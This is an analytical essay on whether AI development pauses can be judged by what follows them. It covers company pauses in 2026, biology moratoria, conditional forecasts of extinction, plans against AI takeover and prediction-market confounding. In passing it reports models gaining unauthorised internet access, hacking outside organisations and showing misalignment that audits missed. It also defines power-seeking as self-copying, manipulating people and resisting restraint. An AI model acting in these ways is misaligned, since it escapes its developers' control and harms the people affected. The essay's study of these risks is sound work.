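On 30 November Anthropic said that it would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The delay is the best counterexample on record to the claim that pauses follow alarms, and it is one of the longest in the table.

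How much this counts against the claim depends on what we mean by an alarm. Anthropic had plenty of reasons to worry, even if no single event was decisive. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the previous few months had convinced him of the need to slow down. The first reason he gave was the speed of AI progress since about the summer. By November, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

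The decision also came before the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share-offering documents of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month. Anthropic therefore probably made the decision within weeks of the September disclosures by OpenAI and Google.

If "alarm" covers any growing worry, the claim that pauses follow alarms can't be false. A stricter test would count only specific evidence that the company itself gives as its reason. Eight of the ten rows pass this test, all except Anthropic's two from November. But the calculations in the previous section require only that pauses are more common when the risk is higher, so a gradual rise in danger affects them in the same way as a sudden event.

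Tech Trenches suspects a commercial motive for the delay. Amodei announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and nobody outside the company can check the original date. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement in a share-offering document carries legal risk. If companies sometimes paused to improve their reputation, those pauses would be the most useful to study, because the reason for them would have less to do with danger, but outsiders can't tell them apart from the others.

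### Calls to pause that did not follow one incident

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and no accident preceded it. The signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand or control.

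No major AI company announced a pause in response. Three years later, companies stopped parts of their work within days or weeks of serious incidents. This fits the idea that alarms lead to pauses, but it is a single comparison, and much else had changed by 2026. Models were far more capable, and a two-week halt to some training is a much smaller step than a six-month pause by everyone.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was more modest than the 2023 letter. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it called for preparations to slow AI development if that became necessary. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. Details of the Hugging Face incident then entered the debate about the letter and, according to the same commentary, left many people "far more alarmed". The calls for restraint in 2023 and 2026 were thus based more on foresight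 than the pauses were. A forecaster who treated a well-supported open letter as a sign that a pause was near would have been wrong in 2023.

### Pauses tied to test results

A company can decide in advance which evidence will make it stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI held back parts of Astra from 7 August, while its evidence was still preliminary, and confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. By then it considered the safeguards good enough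 to release the model.

Under a rule like this, the indication is written into the policy, so anyone who later studied the effect of such pauses would know what had prompted them. Doctors, by contrast, often had reasons for prescribing digoxin that nobody recorded. Researchers could also use a regression discontinuity design, comparing models that scored just above the threshold with models that scored just below it. The two groups would be almost equally dangerous, but developers would have paused work only on the models above the threshold.

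The design needs many models near the threshold, and Astra was the first that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. If developers always followed the rule, weighting, as used in the zidovudine study, would also be difficult to use. It needs some untreated cases of every kind, here models whose developers did not pause, and no developer would continue with a model far above the threshold.

A policy tied to tests also responds only to what the tests detect. In a later analysis of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of such severe misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what the developers intended. OpenAI's existing tests had also missed the failures of its long-running model. Most of the alarms in the table came from accidents, everyday use or internal reviews. The Astra tests are the clearest case of a planned test that raised the alarm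 before anything went wrong.

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reported that the company rolled back this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued.

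Under the original promise, whether Anthropic paused would have depended only on how dangerous the model was. A company that also considers its rivals will pause less often when competition is fierce. The change therefore affects estimates of what pausing does, as well as the number of pauses. It adds an error from competition, which makes pausing look better than it is, to the existing error from alarm.

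Anthropic has nevertheless paused alone since then. Tech Trenches cites a post from October in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company that is ahead can pause more easily than one that is behind, so the pauses on record may be better evidence about leading developers than about the rest.

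Amodei now wants the law to tie pauses to test results across the industry. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait applies whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it should be less prone to confounding by indication than any pause in the table. It is also much milder, since Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research during that time.

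### Two moratoria in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents into a bacterium common in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including any that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They acknowledged that the risks were potential and had not yet been demonstrated. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated danger.

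Scientists agreed to this moratorium because they foresaw a danger, before anyone had fallen ill. The field was small, and many of its leading figures knew one another, which made it easier to agree on a halt. In the terms of the second calculation, coordination capacity was high. Later experience suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than the scientists had feared, and governments relaxed the rules. There might have been no disasters even without the moratorium, so we can learn little about what it achieved from their absence.

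In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017. Concern about possible future harm contributed to this pause, too. Scientists had been arguing about the research since 2011, when two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers had voluntarily suspended such work for about a year from January 2012.

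The government paused funding for gain-of-function research only after a series of laboratory accidents in 2014. One federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff at a third site found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents came from gain-of-function experiments, but the government learned from them that its laboratories were less careful than it had thought, and it restricted the research it feared most. OpenAI similarly tightened its controls on Astra after an incident that did not involve Astra.

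The two moratoria show that a pause can happen without alarm. They also suggest that a warning can circulate for years without effect until an accident makes it urgent.

### What the pauses did, and how they differ from a global one

OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer to strengthen its security, and in September another of its models gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. The September incident does not establish that the pause failed. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring in between, so it was more likely to notice a problem, and nobody knows what would have happened in September without the earlier work.

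Pauses can also produce new alarms. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and the company fixed them before resuming training on 1 October. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix as faulty. An alarm can therefore result from one pause and be a reason for the next, like the CD4 count in the zidovudine study.

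These figures come from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Even a verified count of repairs would not measure the change in the risk of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened, with or without a pause, so researchers cannot count deaths as they did with digoxin.

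The pauses in risk estimates are often far larger than any of these, such as a years-long halt by governments around the world. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations throughout its August 2026 pause. Anthropic released new models in September and November while it delayed the next one. Amodei (2026) announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently does not regard six weeks at one company as a pause in that sense.

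Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Anthropic's six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, while a slowdown of several years would require China to slow down as well.

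A global pause would probably happen for different reasons too. A company's executives can stop a training run within days, but dozens of governments would agree to stop for years only after a much worse alarm, or with much more coordination capacity, than any company needed in 2026. Both common causes in the previous section's calculations would then be stronger, so the record of company pauses probably understates how much those causes could distort an estimate for a global pause.

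## Forecasts of AI catastrophe conditional on pauses, shutdowns and plans

No AI catastrophe has happened, so any estimate of the risk conditional on a pause is a judgment. Forecasting organizations and individual researchers have published several such estimates, along with others that readers could easily mistake for them, and they differ even on whether caution goes with higher or lower risk. In two of the examples below, extinction is two to four times as likely if developers shut down a dangerous AI as if they don't. In two others, catastrophe is only about a fifth or a tenth as likely if AI develops slowly or under a cautious plan. Much of this disagreement arises because the questions describe very different scenarios.

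### Shutting down an AI that seeks power

The best-documented example comes from a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It tested whether interviews with experts could produce better forecasting questions about AI risk, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The main survey dates from July 2023, three years before most of the incidents and pauses in the previous section.

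Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events, to name events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. The team turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters and 11 experts rate a selection of them. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. Only four to six of the experts answered each question.

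One question is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it has sought power. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. Seeking power includes hacking, taking control of a bank account or a weapon, manipulating people into acting on its behalf, copying itself, and resisting its developers' attempts to restrain it. The developers can act voluntarily or because a regulator forces them to.

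McCaslin and colleagues divided each person's estimate of the probability of extinction given a shutdown by that person's overall estimate. A relative risk like those in the medical studies would instead divide by the probability given no shutdown. The ratio averaged 2.4 among the eight superforecasters and 1.4 among the five experts who answered. The experts' corresponding ratio given no shutdown was 0.6. Multiplying the experts' average overall estimate of 17% by 1.4 and 0.6 gives an extinction risk of about 24% with a shutdown and 10% without one.

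The question combines a diagnosis with a treatment. The answer can be "yes" only if an AI has already tried to gain power, while "no" covers every world in which no AI did, including worlds where AI never became capable of it. The risk of extinction can therefore be more than twice as high given a "yes", even though hardly anyone thinks that switching off an AI that is hacking banks more than doubles the risk. A study of digoxin would have the same confounding if it compared patients who got the drug after collapsing with everyone else in the country.

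Under the question's wording, a failed attempt to disable the AI also counts as a yes, so the worlds with a "shutdown" include some in which the AI escaped.

The interviewers asked people for events that would raise their estimate of the risk, and one expert suggested power-seeking behavior that leads to a shutdown. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links between events and extinction need not be causal, and that the interviewers did not ask about causes. FRI leaves the causal question to a separate stage of research, in which forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most. A reader who saw the figures without the wording and took them for the effect of shutting down an AI would be misreading them.

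Another question from the same survey shows how forecasters use a condition as a clue to the kind of world they are in. The condition was that, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that both passes demanding tests of general ability and satisfies experts that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intended. This made the experts more worried, with an average ratio of 1.5, and the superforecasters slightly less worried, with a ratio of 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have reasoned that a world with no aligned advanced AI probably has no advanced AI at all.

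### How firm the answers are

The superforecasters had all put the risk of extinction below 1%, and almost all the experts had put it at 5% or more. McCaslin and colleagues therefore can't say whether the gap between the 2.4 and the 1.4 reflects training, forecasting skill or prior opinion.

Seven of the superforecasters took part in a follow-up survey in early 2024, and their average estimate of extinction risk had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Five of them gave the same estimate as before. The other two had raised theirs about fourfold in less than a year, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. That is more than the average change the superforecasters expected from learning that an AI had sought power and its developers had tried to shut it down.

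Many forecasters also struggled with the task. At first, some gave answers implying that the probability of both extinction and the event in the question was higher than the total probability of extinction. The survey software prompted them to fix such contradictions, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that people can make accurate conditional forecasts.

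When the researchers resampled the superforecasters' answers to see how much the rankings depended on individuals, the shutdown question held up better than any other question about the later decades. The direction of the answer is also what you would expect from the wording. Both groups seem to have seen a shutdown as bad news, but the difference between 2.4 and, say, 1.8 deserves little weight.

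### The same question with two traders

FRI also posted its questions on public forecasting sites, including Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. In a copy of the page from May 2026, the chance of extinction on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* was 45% if, by 2050, developers had shut down an AI for seeking power, and 13% if they hadn't. The ratio is 3.5, compared with 2.3 for the experts.

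Apparently only two people had traded, and the prices contradict one another. The overall risk of extinction must lie between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't, so the prices for the shutdown question imply an overall risk between 13% and 45%. Another pair of prices on the same page, for whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, implies one between 5% and 13%. Both ranges can be right only if the overall risk is 13%, a shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain. With more traders, someone would probably have profited from the contradiction.

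The Manifold figures are also far from other forecasts. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers the overall risk without any condition. In October 2025 its forecast was 2%, with 76 people contributing. The Manifold figures are useful mainly as an example of how a conditional price can look like a measurement.

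### When a warning shot is good news

Will Aldred, a reader of FRI's announcement of the study, asked about another of the experts' answers, which concerned a "warning shot". This is an incident that shows people how dangerous AI could become before a worse one happens. In the experts' scenario, AI systems lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs by 2030. The experts put the probability of extinction if this happened at 1.9 times their overall estimate. Aldred accepted that such an event would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had believed, but he said it might also push governments and companies to act, and he didn't think it obvious which effect would be larger.

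The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It also pointed to another of its studies, with many of the same people, which asked about "escalating warning shots" that kill many people or cause enormous damage. The concerned participants in that study said such warning shots would lower their estimate of the risk.

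These participants must have expected a strong response. A deadly incident is evidence of danger, so the response would have to lower the risk by more than the incident raised their estimate of it. In the first calculation, the risk was 40% if governments carried on after an alarm and about 5% if there was no alarm. Even if governments responded to every alarm, they would have to cut the 40% risk to less than about an eighth of that for the risk to be lower after an alarm than without one.

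The participants may not have pictured such extreme numbers, and FRI did not report in its reply how far their estimates fell. Their answer is still better evidence of the value of responding to an alarm than the shutdown figures are. But it doesn't specify the response, so readers can't attribute the improvement to a pause in particular.

Two further figures seem to use the right comparison, between similar alarms with and without a good response. FRI asked about a world in which AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the response is inadequate. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in that world averaged 23 times their overall estimate, though a single strong opinion greatly influenced this question's score. Manifold's two traders priced extinction at 66% after a catastrophe if the response was inadequate and 4% if it was adequate.

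But the question defines a response as inadequate if a panel of experts judges that it has reduced the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%. The comparison is therefore between treatments that worked and treatments that didn't. A government that ordered a long pause that companies evaded would fall in the same group as one that did nothing. Someone deciding whether to order a pause can't choose whether it will work. On lbiii's question page, Metaculus listed a related forecast by 34 people, who put the chance of an inadequate response after such a disaster at 80%.

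### A restriction without an alarm

The FRI survey also included a Metaculus question about something closer to a pause. It asked whether, before 2050, any US federal, state or local authority would legally limit the computing power available to companies, projects or individuals. The question doesn't specify a reason for the limit, such as alarm about AI.

Superforecasters considered the computing question far less informative than the shutdown question. McCaslin and colleagues score each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. The shutdown question scored 1.59% and the computing question 0.13%. For a forecaster who starts at an extinction risk of 0.25% and considers a limit as likely as not, a score of 0.13% would mean moving to about 0.28% on one answer and 0.22% on the other. The score doesn't show whether a limit would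 raise or lower the forecaster's estimate.

The superforecasters may have expected such limits to make little difference, which would be reasonable, since a minor city ordinance would satisfy the wording. Or they may have expected a limit to help but also taken it as a sign that something had gone wrong, so that the two considerations roughly cancelled. Strong opposing effects can leave a comparison showing little difference, as in the earlier example of alarm and coordination capacity. A low score therefore isn't evidence that limits on computing power would be useless.

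### A workshop where disaster causes the pause

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a six-month pause, held a two-day workshop on policies to reduce AI risk. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part. On average, five or six of them answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one of them, "The Pause Perdures", society has decided not to build AI much more capable than GPT-4, and laws and institutions enforce the limit. The participants who worked on this scenario wrote a story of how it might come about.

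In the story, terrorists in 2026 use a model about as capable as GPT-5 to hack into politicians' emails and security cameras in several countries and blackmail them, partly with material the model has faked. Many politicians resign, several kill themselves and one is assassinated. The press coverage builds support for a pause, and the United States leads the way to a treaty banning the largest training runs. China resists at first but joins because access to AI chips depends on it.

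The disaster in this story causes the alarm, but the world is also well equipped to coordinate. Only three groups of companies and the US government can train such models, export controls have left China at least five years behind, and new chip technology lets the authorities monitor computing power and shut it off remotely. A forecaster who took this story as the meaning of "a pause" would be estimating the risk in a world that had suffered a frightening attack, which raises the estimate, and could also enforce a treaty, which lowers it.

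Workshop participants also gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict computing power for training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. Any disaster counted as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought there was an 80% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030.

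So these forecasters expected restrictions to be about three times as likely after an alarm, compared with ten times in the first calculation. Even with this weaker link, a pause that cuts the risk by about two-fifths would look slightly harmful. If the chance of a pause were 30% after an alarm and 10% otherwise, with the other inputs unchanged, the risk would be 15.4% given a pause and 13.8% given none.

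In other forecasts from the workshop, by contrast, the risk was lower with restrictions. Participants estimated the chance that programs that let a language model call itself repeatedly would keep improving themselves. They put it at 90% without restrictions on how software can access the models, 67% with them, and 60% with export controls on powerful models as well. The workshop report describes efforts to make the restrictions more likely as "potentially a high impact intervention".

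That conclusion treats a conditional probability as an interventional one. This may be harmless here, because the workshop was meant to find useful policies, so participants probably imagined adding the restrictions to the world they knew, without asking what would have led to them. But the workshop's estimate of the chance of the restrictions by 2027 was only 7%. The rarer a measure is, the more a forecaster can infer from its adoption about the circumstances, and participants thought the most likely cause was an incident. If they had kept that in mind while answering, the 67% would reflect both the benefit of the restrictions and the greater danger implied by an incident, and the true benefit would be larger than 23 points.

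### Slow progress and political will

A newer survey asked experts about the pace of AI instead of a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one world in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030 and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance of a deadly global catastrophe involving AI:

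| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A pause might cut the long-run risk by less than the four-fifths that the forecasts for slow progress suggest. Forecasters on both sides did say that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society and its laws less time to adapt, and a pause would give them some of that time. But progress could also be slow because powerful AI turns out to be very hard to build, or because investors lose interest. If it is hard to build, the systems of 2050 will also be weaker and so cause fewer catastrophes. A government can slow research by decree, but it can't make the underlying problem harder. Technical difficulty would therefore confound these forecasts as good health confounded the hormone studies, making slow progress look more protective than a deliberate slowdown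 would be.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the widest range of figures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compares five plans for preventing AI systems from taking over, ordered from most to least political will needed.

| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | About 10 years, with AI advancing slowly under control |
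| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The 2 to 9 months by which it leads |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. The difference of 68 percentage points probably reflects both the effects of the plans and the kinds of world that would adopt them. The plans work by giving researchers time, which would help in any world. But a world that adopts plan A also has governments that can cooperate for a decade, companies that accept limits, and leaders who take the danger seriously. Those things would reduce the risk even without the extra time.

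Political will, as Greenblatt ranks it, is close to coordination capacity in the second calculation, and it likewise makes slowing down look better than it is. Separating the two effects would require a risk estimate for a mismatched case, such as ten extra years of research in a world with the politics of plan E. This could happen if a war cut off the supply of chips and nobody used the delay especially wisely. Time would explain most of the difference in risk between the plans if the risk in that world were near 7%, and political will would explain most of it if the risk were near 75%.

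A government in plan C's political conditions that is considering a ten-year halt can't assume that the halt would give it plan A's 7% risk. A campaigner who hopes to increase political will has more reason to rely on that figure, because the treatment they propose is political will itself, which would bring caution and cooperation along with the time.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

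Under Cornfield's rule, from the first section, a hidden common cause can explain a risk ratio only if it multiplies the risk by at least that ratio and is at least that many times more common in one group than in the other. Either number can equal the ratio only if the other is unlimited. Otherwise both must be higher.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, takes account of this. Suppose a hidden cause is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk by *b*. The largest relative risk it can produce by itself is:

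a × b / (a + b − 1)

In the invented drug example from the first section, severe illness was 6.5 times as common among patients on the drug and multiplied the risk of death by up to 8. Under the formula, confounding of that strength could distort the relative risk by a factor of up to 3.9. It actually distorted the relative risk from 0.73 to 2.3, a factor of about 3.1.

The E-value is the smallest number that *a* and *b* can both equal while still explaining the whole association. For a relative risk of R, it is:

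E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If R is below 1, we use 1/R instead. For the experts' answers about a shutdown, R is 1.4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, and E is about 4.1. To explain this ratio if shutdowns made no difference to the risk of extinction, some common cause would have to be present about four times as often in worlds with a shutdown and also multiply the risk about fourfold. If one of these two factors were less than 4.1, the other would have to be more.

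If shutdowns reduce the risk, the common cause has to be even stronger. If a shutdown cut the risk by a quarter, for example, the common cause would have to explain a ratio of 3.1 instead of 2.3, and the E-value would be 5.7.

The table applies the formula to the figures in this section. The first two rows cover extinction, the third a deadly global catastrophe and the fourth an AI takeover, so the levels of risk aren't comparable.

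| Source | Comparison | Risk in the first case | Risk in the second case | Ratio of the higher to the lower | E-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCaslin and colleagues, experts | Shutdown after power-seeking, or none | 24% | 10% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Manifold | Shutdown after power-seeking, or none | 45% | 13% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, by 2100 | Slow progress, or rapid | 2% | 10% | 5 | 9.5 |
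| Greenblatt | Most political will, or least | 7% | 75% | 10.7 | 20.9 |

The first E-value is only approximate, because averages of ratios do not combine exactly. If seven of the eight superforecasters had left their risk estimates unchanged conditional on a shutdown, and the eighth had multiplied theirs by 12, the average ratio would still be 2.4, although nobody would have given that answer. The real answers were probably less lopsided, but the problem still shows in the superforecasters' figures. They gave a shutdown a 38% chance. For one person with that estimate and a ratio of 2.4, the ratio given no shutdown would have to be 0.14, and the relative risk would be about 17. The experts' figures fit together much better. With their 54% chance of a shutdown, the ratios of 1.4 and 0.6 average out to 1.03, close to the 1 that a single consistent forecaster would have.

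In medicine, a large E-value is reassuring because few unrecorded habits or illnesses are that powerful. It is much less reassuring here because the suspected cause is part of the condition itself. Greenblatt's plans differ in political will by design, so *a* is in effect unlimited, and political will would need to change the risk by a factor of only 10.7, not 20.9, to account for the entire gap. A factor that large is quite plausible in a comparison between a decade of international cooperation and almost no effort.

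The alarm in the shutdown question is a similar case. Every world with a shutdown has one, so its strength as an explanation depends on how often an AI seeks power in worlds where nobody tries to shut it down. If shutdowns themselves do nothing, the alarm would need these strengths to produce the experts' ratio of 2.3:

| How often an AI seeks power in worlds without a shutdown | How much the alarm must multiply the risk |
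| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7 times |
| 25% | 4.2 times |
| 40% | 21 times |
| 43% or more | No multiple is enough |

In 2023, a forecaster could reasonably assume that most worlds without a shutdown were also worlds without power-seeking AI. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations, which is on FRI's list of power-seeking behaviors. Models of that kind cost far more than $5 million. The alarm has therefore arguably happened already, whether or not any developer goes on to destroy a system, and a forecaster today would have to assume it in every world, with or without a shutdown. It could no longer explain any of the difference between the two groups of worlds, although the severity of later alarms still could. If news of power-seeking was the main reason for the experts' 1.4 and 0.6, their answers to the same question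 should now be closer to 1.

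## Prediction markets and the attempt to randomize decisions

More traders would have removed the contradictions between Manifold's prices in the previous section, but not the confounding. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and readers treat a contract's price as the probability of the event. Some people want governments to choose policies by these prices, and the dispute over that idea has produced several proposals for estimating P(Y | do(X)) from bets.

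### How a conditional market works

Suppose that a contract costs p dollars and pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens, but the exchange refunds the buyer if governments never pause AI development. Writing X for a pause and Y for a catastrophe, the buyer's expected profit is:

P(X) × [P(Y | X) − p]

The buyer's expected profit is zero when p equals P(Y | X). Traders buy below that price and sell above it, so their bets push the price towards it. The chance of a pause affects how much they can expect to win, but not the break-even price. Another contract, which refunds the buyer if governments pause, gives the risk without a pause in the same way.

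If every trader accepted the inputs of calculation 1, the pause contract would trade at about 21 cents and the no-pause contract at about 11 cents, although pausing in that example cuts the risk from 15.5% to 9.6%. The traders could all know this and still not correct the price, because anyone who sold the pause contract at 9.6 cents would lose about 11 cents on average whenever governments paused. A contract on human extinction could also never pay its holder, so a real market would have to use a less extreme outcome, such as an AI incident that killed many people.

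In 2022 a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) calculated the chance of a launch without a no-fly zone from two other markets, which gave a 5% chance of a no-fly zone and a 6% chance of a launch. Cases with a no-fly zone account for 0.9 points of the 6% (0.05 × 18%). Dividing the other 5.1 points by the 95% chance that NATO declares no such zone gives a 5.4% chance of a launch in that case.

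Dynomight thinks the gap probably reflects the danger of NATO and Russian planes clashing. But declaring a no-fly zone might also be a sign that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to send tanks next. By the E-value formula, aggressive leadership could explain the whole ratio of 3.3 only if it were about six times as common in worlds with a no-fly zone and multiplied the risk of a launch about sixfold. Associations that strong seem unlikely, so the danger of clashes probably explains at least part of the gap.

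### Seven possible worlds

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates the problem most clearly. It describes a hypothetical 2016 American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, in which voters worry that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, will attack an American city with a nuclear weapon. The example has seven equally likely states of the world.

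| State | Rebels overthrow Kim | Election winner | Nuclear attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

The example assumes that the president has no effect on whether an attack happens. Installing the other candidate would leave the last column unchanged, so the risk is 2/7 whoever the voters choose. But Clinton wins in states 1, 2 and 5, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in states 3, 4, 6 and 7, one of which has an attack. The market price of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters who relied on these prices would elect Bush for safety, but this would not reduce the risk.

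Anders_H compares this to confounding in epidemiology. Kim's survival in power is a common cause of Clinton's victory and the attack, just as alarm is a common cause of a pause and a catastrophe. A reader objected that if everyone knew Kim's fate before voting, both prices would be 1/2 if he had survived and 0 if he had fallen. Anders_H replied that the bias affects bets placed before the news arrives. A market on AI pauses that opened today would have the same problem, because nobody knows yet which alarms will come.

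One remedy in the post is for the government to make a binding promise that the market alone will choose the president, close the betting on a fixed date, and reverse every trade in the contract on the loser. The market can then use only one measure of success, since different candidates might come out ahead on two different measures. The exchange may also have to recover winnings that traders have already withdrawn.

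The other remedy is to run separate markets for each state of the confounder and combine them with the adjustment formula. The risk under Clinton would be 1/2 if Kim stayed and 0 if he fell. Weighting these risks by the probabilities that Kim stays (4/7) and falls (3/7) gives the correct risk of 2/7. The same calculation works for Bush.

Anders_H doubts that this is practical. The number of markets doubles with each yes-or-no confounder, so ten confounders would require 1,024 markets per candidate, and nearly all of them would end in refunds. Traders might also disagree about what the confounders were, and the exchange would have to start again if expert opinion changed while the contracts were running. A reader who had published on causal inference replied that some causal structures require far fewer markets. But someone would still have to know the structure, and for AI pauses even a list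 of what counts as an alarm would be controversial.

### Decision selection bias

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using conditional markets to advise decision-makers in 1999. He later developed the idea into futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. He calls the gap between what follows a decision and what the decision causes "decision selection bias". In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he illustrates it with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. The numbers here are invented:

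| | Share price if the board keeps the chief executive | Share price if it dismisses them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy company | $100 | $90 |
| Troubled company | $60 | $80 |
| Average | $80 | $85 |

Traders think the two rows are equally likely, so given what they know, dismissal is better by $5 on average. The board knows which row it is in and will choose the option with the higher price. Traders therefore expect the board to keep the chief executive if the company is healthy and dismiss them if it is troubled. The contracts trade at $100 for keeping and $80 for dismissing, which makes keeping appear to be the better choice.

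Hanson says he picked his version of this example as a worst case, and that the bias is rare across the other patterns he has drawn. He had already called the problem uncommon in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. This is less reassuring for AI pauses. A pause has downsides that a contract on catastrophe doesn't cover, such as lost income and lost ground to rivals, so governments would probably hold off until the danger looked serious. In eight of the ten company pauses in 2026, the company waited in this way.

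His remedies are more useful than his estimate of how rare the problem is. The bias arises only if decision-makers act on information that is missing from the prices. He therefore proposes letting decision-makers and their advisers trade, announcing exactly when the decision will happen, and reading the prices just before it.

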